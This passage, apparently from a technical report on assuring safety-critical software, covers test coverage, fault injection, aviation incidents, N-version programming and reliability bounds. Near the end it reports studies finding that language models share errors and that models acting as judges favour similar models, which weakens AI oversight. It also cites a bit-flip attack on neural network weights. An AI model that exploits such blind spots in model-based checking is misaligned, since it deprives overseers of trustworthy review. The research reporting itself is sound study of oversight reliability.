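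Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on the disagreement in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen et al., 2020), which argues that holding test-suite size fixed is a mistake. Developers write tests to try out a feature or reproduce a bug, and the number of tests follows from that. They don't decide to write 30 tests and then pick them at random. The number also means little, because one test may check a single function and another the whole program.

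One statistical objection to controlling for test suite size is that size and coverage rise together so closely that holding size fixed removes most of the variation in coverage. The remaining correlation between coverage and fault detection will be weaker whether or not coverage helps to find faults. The data also fit several causal explanations. Size may drive both coverage and fault detection, but it is equally possible that developers write more tests to raise coverage and that the added coverage finds the faults.

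A further problem arises in studies that record whether each set of tests found one particular fault. The answer is then yes or no, and its correlation with a continuous measure such as the share of mutants killed has a ceiling below 1. If the continuous measure follows a normal distribution and a proportion *p* of the test sets find the fault, the ceiling is

*r*ₘₐₓ = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*)),

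where *z* is the point on the standard normal curve that a proportion *p* of values exceed. The ceiling is about 0.8 when half the sets find the fault and 0.58 when only a tenth or as many as nine-tenths do.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a pool of 6,068 tests, 23 of which detect a certain fault. The chance that a random tenth of the pool misses all 23 is roughly 0.9²³, or 9 percent, so about 91 percent of such samples find the fault. The correlation between coverage and detection then cannot exceed 0.56, and a researcher using the ordinary scale could mistake a perfect relationship for a moderate one. Inozemtseva and Holmes correlated coverage with the share of mutants detected instead of a yes-or-no result, so this objection does not apply directly to their study, but the objections about random selection and fixing size do.

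Chen and colleagues compared methods of choosing tests, using 231 real faults from open-source Java programs. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it added coverage. On average, the sets chosen this way were more likely to find the fault than random sets of the same size, but sets that reached all the coverage available still missed many faults. The researchers also took sets that found a fault and cut them down to just enough tests to preserve coverage. Many of the smaller sets no longer found the fault. When the sets were cut down so that they still detected the same mutants (copies of the program with small deliberate changes), most of them still found it.

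Choosing tests to increase coverage works better than choosing them at random, but it stops helping early. Once a test has run a line, running it again with an input more likely to expose a fault does not increase line coverage.

### Tests generated to reach full coverage

The Java studies used ordinary programs and tests that developers had written for other purposes. Gay and colleagues instead examined what happens in critical systems when a tool generates tests specifically to reach full coverage. They studied four systems from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and the two parts of the infusion pump.

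The researchers created 250 mutants of each system. They used a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states, to find test inputs that satisfied each coverage criterion. They then reduced these tests to small sets that kept the same coverage, and matched each set with random tests that ran for the same total number of steps. The table gives the median results for MC/DC when the tests checked only the system's outputs, as is usual.

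| System | MC/DC reached | Mutants found by tests generated for MC/DC | Mutants found by random tests of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 100% | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 100% | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Cockpit display manager, part 1 | 100% | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display manager, part 2 | 95% | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 92% | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 92% | 31.6% | 11.3% |
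| Infusion pump, alarms | 91% | 40.5% | 14.6% |

In all four avionics systems, the tests generated for MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests. In the first part of the display manager, the MC/DC tests achieved 100 percent MC/DC but missed more than 80 percent of the faults.

The main reason is that the generated tests did only what was needed to satisfy the criterion. They were short, often one or two steps long, and left most inputs at their default values. A test would make a condition change the result of its decision, which is enough for MC/DC, but later code would then hide the effect before it reached an output. When the researchers also checked all the internal variables, the generated tests for the first part of the display manager found 88.6 percent of the faults instead of 18.6 percent, with the same coverage. However, it is rarely practical for engineers to work out the correct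 value of every internal variable.

Random tests did badly on the other three systems because much of the behaviour in those systems depends on particular input sequences that rarely occur at random. On the docking model, random tests reached less than half of the available MC/DC. Generated tests did far better on that model but still found less than half of the faults.

Gay and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, observable MC/DC, which requires each condition's effect to reach an output that the test checks. In all seven systems, tests generated for it found more faults than random test sets of equal size. They found 90.5 percent of the faults in the first part of the display manager, but still only 26.9 percent in the docking model, and they are harder to generate.

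Coverage was more useful as a filter for random tests. The researchers generated 1,000 random tests for each system and kept only those that increased MC/DC. In the avionics systems, the filtered sets found 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points more faults than unfiltered random sets of the same size. The other three systems showed little or no gain, mostly because the random tests had not reached the difficult code.

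The researchers scored the mutants against expected results from a correct version of the system. This gave the generated tests an advantage, because a tester working from faulty code has no correct version.

### Errors that coverage gaps revealed

Dupuy and Leveson provide the best-documented case in favour of MC/DC. At the time of their study, many people in aviation thought the criterion expensive and nearly useless, but companies did not publish the data that could have settled the question. Dupuy and Leveson studied the attitude control software of the HETE-2 satellite, about 6,000 lines of C that kept the satellite pointing in the right direction. A software failure could have meant losing the satellite. They tested the software against its specification, measured the MC/DC coverage those tests achieved, and then designed more tests to fill the gaps.

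The most important error concerned the satellite's four solar paddles. An early version of the software stored their state as a single bit, with 1 meaning that they had opened. The programmers later changed this to four bits, one for each paddle, so the value was 15 when all four were open. Parts of the code still checked for 1, so the software treated fully open paddles as closed and used the wrong mass distribution figures for the satellite. The two sets of figures were similar enough that the simulated satellite behaved almost normally, and the functional tests passed. The coverage tool revealed the error by showing that one side of the decision never ran.

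The same variable also blocked a route between two of the software's operating modes. Nobody had noticed, because the specification did not mention that route.

Most of the other gaps were in error handling. The satellite had two magnetometers, one as a backup, and no functional test had simulated a failure of either. A new test that selected an invalid magnetometer crashed the program. Another showed that an error in one sun sensor made the software discard the data from all the sun sensors, which was reasonable for a brief interruption but not for a permanent failure. The software also contained checks for a clock that jumps back to a lower value, and the functional tests had never run them. Measuring coverage can reveal that a check like this is untested, but it can't reveal that a check is missing, because there is no code to report as unexecuted.

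Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that finding the errors justified this effort and that simpler criteria would not have been enough. The first conclusion is more convincing than the second. By their own account, decision coverage would also have revealed the paddle error, and the problem that only MC/DC exposed was not crucial. Only 11 percent of the decisions in the program had more than one condition, so the two criteria were equivalent for most decisions.

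The study covers a single program and has no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same testers would have found if they had spent that 40 percent of their time on more functional tests. Still, the way they found the errors explains why their result differs from that of Gay and colleagues. On HETE-2, for each gap in coverage, a person had to ask what the software was supposed to do in that situation, and several times the specification did not say. The model checker used by Gay and colleagues only had to find an input that would close the gap.

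### Coverage of tests written by AI

Large language models can now write tests in bulk, usually by reading the code under test. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined 101,123 such tests from 11 models, most of them released in 2025. The tests were for 318 Java methods that had each once contained a real bug. Every model received both the buggy and the corrected version of each method. A bug counted as detected if at least one test failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one.

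When the models worked from correct code, coverage was a reasonable way to compare them. Models whose tests had higher branch coverage also tended to kill more mutants, with a correlation of 0.82 across 13 model settings. Among one model's tests, coverage was a much weaker guide to which were better, and most correlations were below 0.2. Unlike in the study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, the number of tests a model wrote made little difference to how good they were.

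When the models worked from buggy code, coverage was no longer a reliable sign that the tests would find the bug. A model that sees only the code has to infer what the code was meant to do. If it treats the existing behaviour as correct, it will write a test that runs the faulty line, expects the faulty result and passes. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models sometimes inferred the intended behaviour despite the bug, more often when they also had documentation. Newer models may well be better at this.

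This matters for certification because an assessor cannot assume that the code is correct. A company could give a model the uncovered parts of a program and quickly receive enough passing tests to reach 100 percent coverage. Those tests would have the same weakness as tests a person wrote from the code, and a reviewer could have far more of them to read. Giving the model the requirements and withholding the code would avoid this problem but would leave some coverage gaps for engineers to explain.

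### Reading a coverage figure

An assessor can draw a definite conclusion from a low coverage figure. If the tests ran only 70 percent of the statements, they cannot have revealed a fault in the other 30 percent. The untested code may have no faults, but on HETE-2 it mostly handled sensor failures and other emergencies, where a fault could do a lot of harm.

A high coverage figure rules out only one reason that faulty software might pass its tests, namely that the tests never ran the faulty code. The tests may have run it with the wrong combination of inputs or for too short a time, the effect may never have reached an output that anyone checked, or the requirement may have been wrong. Level A software must reach full MC/DC or have every gap explained, so nearly every program that an assessor sees at that level will have a figure close to 100 percent, and the final figure does little to distinguish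 good testing from bad.

An assessor can learn more from the history of the coverage figure than from its final value. The most useful number is the coverage that the requirements-based tests reached before anyone had looked at the gaps, because nobody could yet have written tests to suit the code. The record of each gap is the next most useful evidence. If the first run reached 94 percent and the engineers traced the rest to two missing requirements and a forgotten maintenance routine, the measurement has revealed real problems. If coverage rose from 70 to 100 percent in a week and no requirement changed, the assessor should ask where the new tests came from.

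## Testing fault tolerance with injected faults and redundant versions

Hardware seldom breaks during a test, so much of the code that ordinary tests never run is fault-handling code, as on the HETE-2 satellite. Fault injection means causing such faults deliberately to see whether the system detects and survives them. Engineers use it to estimate fault-handling coverage, the probability that a system detects and handles a fault when one occurs. Unlike structural coverage, this probability depends on which faults occur in service.

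### The injection procedure

Engineers first choose a fault model, a description of what can go wrong. Common choices are a bit flip (a stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse), a signal stuck at one value, and a message that arrives late or not at all. They then choose a location, such as a memory cell or a wire, and a trigger, the moment or condition at which the fault appears.

Suppose the spoiler software stores its wheel-speed threshold of 72 knots in eight bits, as 01001000. If the first bit flips, the threshold becomes 11001000, or 200 knots, which is faster than the wheels spin on any normal landing.

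The engineers first record a fault-free run. They then repeat it with the same inputs and an injected fault, compare the two runs, and sort the result into one of four classes.

| Outcome | What the engineers see | Example in the spoiler software |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The outputs match the fault-free run | The threshold is 200 knots, but both wheels carry weight, so the spoilers deploy anyway |
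| Detected | A check reports the fault and the planned response follows | A checksum fails and the software reloads the threshold |
| Silently wrong | An output is wrong and nothing reports it | The threshold is 200 knots, the aircraft lands on one wheel in a crosswind, and the spoilers stay shut |
| Crashed | The program stops or hangs | A flip in a memory address halts the processor |

The masked and silently wrong examples have the same flipped bit and differ only in the landing, so a campaign that simulates only ordinary landings would miss the silently wrong result. A masked fault may also still be in memory when the run ends, so engineers have to make the run long enough or inspect the memory afterwards.

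A crash is often less dangerous than a silently wrong output. If a backup computer takes over in time, the crash counts as handled.

In a hypothetical test of 10,000 injected faults, 6,200 are masked, 3,300 are detected and handled, 480 crash the program but lead to a clean switch to the backup, and 20 produce wrong outputs that go undetected. Only those last 20 escaped, so fault-handling coverage is 99.8 percent. Some analysts leave out the masked faults, which gives 20 escapes in 3,800 and coverage of about 99.5 percent. Both figures are legitimate, but the first must be used with the rate of all bit flips, and the second with the rate of bit flips that have some effect. Mixing them up in this example would change the estimated failure rate by a factor of more than two.

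### How much coverage is enough

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, sets numerical targets for how well electronics must handle random hardware faults. The single-point fault metric is the share of the total fault rate that comes from faults that cannot by themselves violate a safety goal, either because they are harmless or because a safety mechanism handles them. The latent-fault metric is the share of those faults that would not stay hidden until a second fault made them dangerous. A broken monitoring circuit that nobody notices is a typical latent fault. The standard also limits the rate at which random hardware failures may violate a safety goal.

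| Automotive level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Violations of a safety goal per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B (recommended) | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| ASIL C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| ASIL D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10⁻⁸ |

The rate of dangerous failures depends on the hardware fault rate as well as these percentages. If a computer has hardware faults at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and one in a hundred is not caught, dangerous failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the ASIL D limit.

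Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is stricter still. To get from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the system can let at most one fault in 10,000 escape. If exactly one in 10,000 did escape, 30,000 random injections would produce no escapes only about 5 percent of the time, so a run with no escapes supports the claim at 95 percent confidence. At one injection a minute, that run takes three weeks. If one fault does escape, the engineers need about 47,000 injections in total to support the same claim, and if they change the software in response, they have to start again.

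Three weeks is a short time to test a claim about events that happen once in a billion hours. The engineers can test this quickly because they inject faults instead of waiting for them to occur, but they have to assume that the injected faults are like the ones that will occur in service.

### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Suppose one real fault in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the fault model, such as a message with the wrong label, and the system handles none of these. The system could handle all 30,000 injected faults and still miss ten times as many real faults as the target allows. Another million injections from the same fault model would not reveal the problem.

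Realistic software faults are especially difficult to choose, because no physical process generates them. In *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2013) ran more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. They found that up to 72 percent of faults injected by a leading method were unrepresentative of those that remain in finished software, because existing regression tests consistently caught them. Faults that survive testing are presumably harder to notice, so a campaign full of easily detected faults may well overstate a system's fault tolerance.

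Neural networks give an extreme example of how much the choice of fault matters. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, flipped bits in the stored weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. When an algorithm chose the most damaging bits, flipping 13 of the 93 million cut accuracy from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among a thousand classes.

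The number format explains part of the difference. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by less than one ten-millionth, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A single weight that large can dominate the network's output. The ResNet-18 weights were 8-bit integers, which a single flip cannot change as much, so the attack needed several flips.

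In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused such flips in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card. Their program repeatedly accessed certain rows of memory until bits in neighbouring rows changed. One flip reduced a classifier's accuracy from about 80 percent to below 1 percent. Error-correcting memory can repair single flips, but it somewhat reduces speed and capacity.

Engineers would want results for random flips if they are worried about radiation, and for chosen flips if they are worried about attackers. Both results are averages over many images, so a flip that barely changes overall accuracy could still make the network miss a pedestrian in front of the car.

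### Spikes in sensor data on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched down abruptly while cruising at 37,000 feet. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and 12 people had serious injuries. *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) explains what happened.

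The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight control computers with speed, altitude and the angle at which the wing meets the air. One unit began sending brief, wildly wrong values, probably because its processor attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The other two kept working correctly, according to the ATSB. Two minutes after the trouble started, the flight control computers responded to false angle readings by pushing the nose down.

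The computers had a filter for bad readings. When one reading jumped away from the others, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds before returning to live data. A second spike present just as this period ended could get through. The ATSB found that the algorithm was generally very effective but could not handle several spikes from one unit spaced 1.2 seconds apart.

This filter would have passed every test that injected a single spike, even 30,000 of them, because the dangerous fault was a pattern of spikes with particular timing. When Airbus developed the software in the early 1990s, its safety assessment did not fully consider the effects of frequent spikes.

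Experience in service would have been just as reassuring. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and the reference units had shown the underlying fault only three times in over 128 million hours of operation. The ATSB records that Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one unit no longer affects it.

### The A320 software withdrawal of November 2025

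A more recent case may have involved a bit flip. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. According to Airbus's message to operators, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the aircraft briefly lost altitude with the autopilot still engaged. Airbus had found that one type of elevator and aileron computer, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104.

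On 28 November, European and US regulators ordered operators to return the affected aircraft to the previous version, L103+. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. SIDC, a Belgian solar research centre, reported that fewer than 100 were still grounded by 1 December.

The cause is still unsettled. In its preliminary text, reproduced by Adam Report (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board says only that Airbus identified the ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor. The investigation was still open in May 2026, when *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reviewed the case.

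Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, explains that high-energy particles from space can flip bits in a processor as well as in memory, and that error-correcting memory doesn't protect the processor's registers. The main defence is to have several channels make the same calculation and to outvote or reject any that disagrees. Software can add another defence. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could find a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

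Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function without this kind of software protection, and that the other channels did not cross-check it, but calls this a guess. If the guess is right, both versions ran on the same hardware and were exposed to the same particles, but only L103+ could tolerate the effects. Fault-injection results for L103+ would then have been poor evidence about L104, even if L104 met every functional requirement.

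### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Running the same program on several computers protects against a bit flip because a particle will normally disturb only one of them. It does not protect against a fault in the program itself. N-version programming tries to extend redundancy to such faults. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter outputs the answer that most of them give.

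Some proponents hoped that voting would make up for less testing of each version. As with redundant hardware, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the versions fail independently, which means that people working separately must make unrelated mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether program versions written independently also fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student's version first had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers used a different set for each version to avoid removing the same faults from all of them.

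All 27 versions then ran on a million random inputs. For every input, the researchers compared 241 results from each version with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted any discrepancy as a failure.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have been expected to fail on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed together. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at 99 percent confidence.

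Some programmers made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled an angle of zero between them but forgot an angle of 180 degrees. That omission made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed on every input that made the second fail.

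A shared education does not easily explain the result, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the same mistakes as others. However, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and nearly all were written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem.

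### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming and co-author of the taxonomy of faults and failures described earlier, objected strongly, as did several of his former students. They argued that the experiment had used a casual development process, too little testing and a problem too small to allow much diversity. Their own study at UCLA had produced six versions in six programming languages, and they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

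Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a voter compares the programs' outputs, not the faults that cause them. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input, as happened in their experiment. Counting identical faults therefore does not test whether programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson found no published evidence that anyone had tested this on the UCLA programs.

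They also denied that their versions were of poor quality. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, compared with 27 percent in an earlier UCLA experiment, although that experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs. The later UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to write diverse versions.

Knight and Leveson's strongest evidence came from a NASA project in which four universities wrote 20 versions using methods similar to those used at UCLA. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, that group also found that the versions did not fail independently. The critics had no comparable data on independence to counter this finding.

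Another disagreement was over what counts as a failure. One critic argued that three versions produce a wrong result only if at least two give similar wrong answers, since otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no usable answer has also failed. Which view makes sense depends on the application. Swedish railway engineers used two programs to control signals and had the lights turn red whenever the programs disagreed, which stops the trains safely. An aircraft can't safely stop in flight, but some of its functions can do without the computer. The Airbus A310 disconnected its flap and slat controls if two programs disagreed for long enough, and backup procedures allowed a safe landing.

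### Why independently written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, why we should expect common failures even if the teams never communicate. They imagined a large population of programs that different programmers might write from one specification. For each input *x*, the difficulty θ(*x*) is the share of those programs that would fail on it. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use is *p*, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input.

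Now choose two programs independently. On one particular input *x*, the first fails with probability θ(*x*) and so does the second, and neither choice affects the other. The probability that both fail on that input is therefore θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ),

where E means the average and Var the variance. The last step is the definition of variance, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. A variance can't be negative, so joint failure is at least as likely as independence predicts. The two are equal only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur.

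In a hypothetical specification, 1 percent of inputs are tricky. Each version fails on a tricky input with probability 0.1 and never fails on the rest.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.01 × 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| Both fail, if independent | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Both actually fail | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |

The two versions fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The first version fails only on difficult inputs, so when it fails, the probability that the second also fails rises from 0.001 to 0.1. This happens even when neither version was copied from the other, because the same inputs are difficult for both.

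Adding versions helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. In one example, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that an average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. For the system to fail less than once in a billion inputs, five versions would have to vote if their failures were independent, but 17 would be needed with a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs. If more than half of all programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

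Nobody can use this formula to calculate the reliability of a new system, because estimating θ for even one input would require many independently written programs. The formula also gives an average over all possible pairs of programs. Eckhardt and Lee acknowledge that a particular pair could have faults that never overlap, but its builders would have to demonstrate that by other means.

### Making the versions different on purpose

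Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each team to use a different method, such as another programming language or testing regime. Different methods may make different inputs difficult. The probability that both versions fail is then *p*_A × *p*_B plus the covariance of the two difficulties, which measures how far they rise and fall together and, unlike a variance, can be negative.

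If method A has trouble with one group of inputs and method B with a completely separate group, the two versions would never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, showed that this is also possible for redundant hardware.

This is a good argument for requiring teams to work differently instead of just keeping them apart, but it doesn't show which differences will help. For example, using two programming languages will not prevent programmers from forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees is also a straight line.

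### Why experiments cannot establish independence

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, works through a case with three versions and a majority vote that shows how much it matters if an assessor is wrong about independence. Each version runs once a second and fails with probability 10⁻⁶ on each run.

If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 × 10⁻¹², or about 10⁻⁸ over the 3,600 runs in an hour. Without independence, the probability of system failure in that hour could be anything from zero to about 10⁻². Each version's reliability is the same in both cases, so the million-fold difference between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² comes from the assumption about how the versions fail together.

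Testing the combined system could in principle show whether the versions fail independently, but joint failures would be too rare to observe. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. With independent versions, the three-version system would fail with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If joint failures actually occurred at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the engineers would most likely see none in 100 years of running the system. If they took this as proof of independence, they would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

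Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove that versions fail independently when the programs fail fairly often, as Knight and Leveson's experiment did, but can never confirm independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. Measuring joint failures directly at that level takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of a single extremely reliable program. Testers therefore cannot justify a reliability claim for a three-version system by testing each version modestly and multiplying the results, although this does not prove that the system is unreliable.

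### What diversity still gains

Using diverse versions can improve reliability even when the versions do not fail independently. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) used the Knight and Leveson data to compare the average single version with the average of all possible three-version systems. On average, a single version failed on about 70 inputs in 100,000 and a three-version system on fewer than four, an improvement by a factor of 19.

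The results from the NASA data were less consistent. The researchers tested the programs under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures, and the improvement ranged from a factor of about 2 to about 64. It tended to be smaller where the versions were more reliable. In the Knight and Leveson data the trend was roughly the opposite, at least when the analysts removed the worst versions one by one. A company with very reliable programs therefore cannot tell in advance how much it would gain by adding more versions.

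Individual systems also varied a lot around the averages. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions. A good average therefore gives only limited assurance to a certifier, who has to judge one particular system.

Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340 as an extra source of confidence, but did not rely on it for certification. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against wrong requirements, which diversity does not prevent. Three teams given the original spoiler requirement would all have written software that kept the spoilers shut in a crosswind, so the voter would not have detected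 the error.

Diverse versions can also reduce the work of testing. Engineers can run two versions on millions of inputs and investigate only the disagreements, without working out the expected result of each test. This finds faults that only one version has but misses shared faults, which would also defeat the voter.

### Shared errors among AI models

Cost was one of the main objections to N-version programming, but language models have largely removed it. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) describes how people have begun generating many versions of a program from one specification. Developers also use one model to check another's work. Both practices are more valuable if different models make different mistakes.

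Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them with different architectures.

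Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted their measure of model similarity for accuracy, since two models that are nearly always right will often agree anyway. They too found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also favoured models similar to themselves.

These studies mostly tested now-outdated models on questions with fixed answers, so the percentages may not carry over to today's code-writing systems. The mechanism in Eckhardt and Lee's model still applies. Suppose two models each get 5 percent of cases wrong, and all of their errors fall within the same difficult tenth of cases, where each is wrong half the time. If their errors were independent across all cases, both would be wrong in 0.25 percent of them. If their errors are independent only within the difficult tenth, both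 are wrong in 2.5 percent of all cases. Adding the second model would still halve the number of undetected errors, provided that somebody investigates every disagreement, but a developer who multiplied the two error rates would expect it to remove 95 percent of them.

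## Calculating what failure-free testing supports

The direct way to measure a system's reliability is to run the finished system and count its failures, since builders cannot multiply the failure rates of redundant versions. Safety-critical software often runs for the whole test without failing. An assessor then has to work out what failure rate a failure-free test of that length can rule out.

Unlike coverage and fault injection, failure-free testing has the advantage that nobody has to guess in advance what the unintended behaviour might be. Any harmful behaviour counts as a failure if it happens during the run and somebody notices it.

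### Why deterministic software has a failure rate

Some engineers reject the idea of a failure rate for software. They argue that a program always gives the same result for the same input and internal state, so each result is either right or wrong. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, answer that being deterministic is different from being predictable.

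The randomness comes from the inputs. Suppose the spoiler software mishandles a touchdown on one wheel while a wheel-speed sensor drops out, and that this combination occurs on one landing in 50,000. The software will fail on every such landing and on no others. Because nobody knows when the next such landing will occur, the failures seem random to the airline, at a rate of about one in 50,000 landings.

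*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) adds that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment. An airline that flies mostly to windy airports might see the same spoiler fault once in 5,000 landings.

### The zero-failure bound

Let *r* be the chance that the system fails in any one hour of use. If the hours are independent, the chance that it gets through *t* hours without failing is (1 − *r*)ᵗ, which is very close to e^(−*rt*) when *r* is small. For 95 percent confidence, the test has to be so long that a system with failure rate *r* would pass it only 5 percent of the time:

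e^(−*rt*) = 0.05, so *t* = ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*.

For 99 percent confidence, the number of failure-free hours needed is about 4.6/*r*. The same formulas work for a system that acts only on demand, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, with demands in place of hours. They are also why it took 30,000 injections to support a claim of one escape in 10,000 injected faults.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Clean hours for 99% confidence | Time for 95%, one copy | Time for 95%, 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year |
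|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years | 1,000 years |

The "95 percent" means that if the true rate were *r* or worse, at most one test in 20 of this length would finish without a failure. The probability that the rate is below *r* also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

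### What the bound assumes

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) insist that the distribution of inputs in testing must be identical to the distribution in use, not just similar. Their example resembles the leftover bench-testing routine in the spoiler software. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a special combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records will usually contain no such cases, because nobody regards maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will occasionally fail, however many failure-free hours the records contain.

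The environment can also matter in ways the developers don't know about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

The test oracle has to detect every failure. If the oracle were the original spoiler requirement, even three billion hours of testing without a detected failure would not show that the requirement was wrong.

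Finally, the software has to stay the same. A failure-free record applies only to one version on one kind of hardware, and the count restarts from zero for a new version unless its developers can show that the change does not matter.

### Butler and Finelli on test duration

Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a system with a permitted failure risk of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. That is about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so the average time to a failure is 10¹⁰ hours. Running a single copy for that many hours would take 1.14 million years, and dividing the hours among 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years. They noted that fault-tolerant systems are usually too expensive to test with more than ten copies.

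The 114 years is only the average wait for one failure. By the 3/*r* rule, 10,000 copies would have to run without failure for about 342 years to give 95 percent confidence.

### Why reliability-growth models do not help enough

Developers find and fix many faults while building the software, and their records show how the failure rate fell before the final version. A reliability-growth model fits a trend to those records and extrapolates it. The hope is that this can replace some of the testing.

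Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, A1, the chance of failure on each input was 0.98 after the first bug was removed and 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each fix cut the failure rate by about three quarters.

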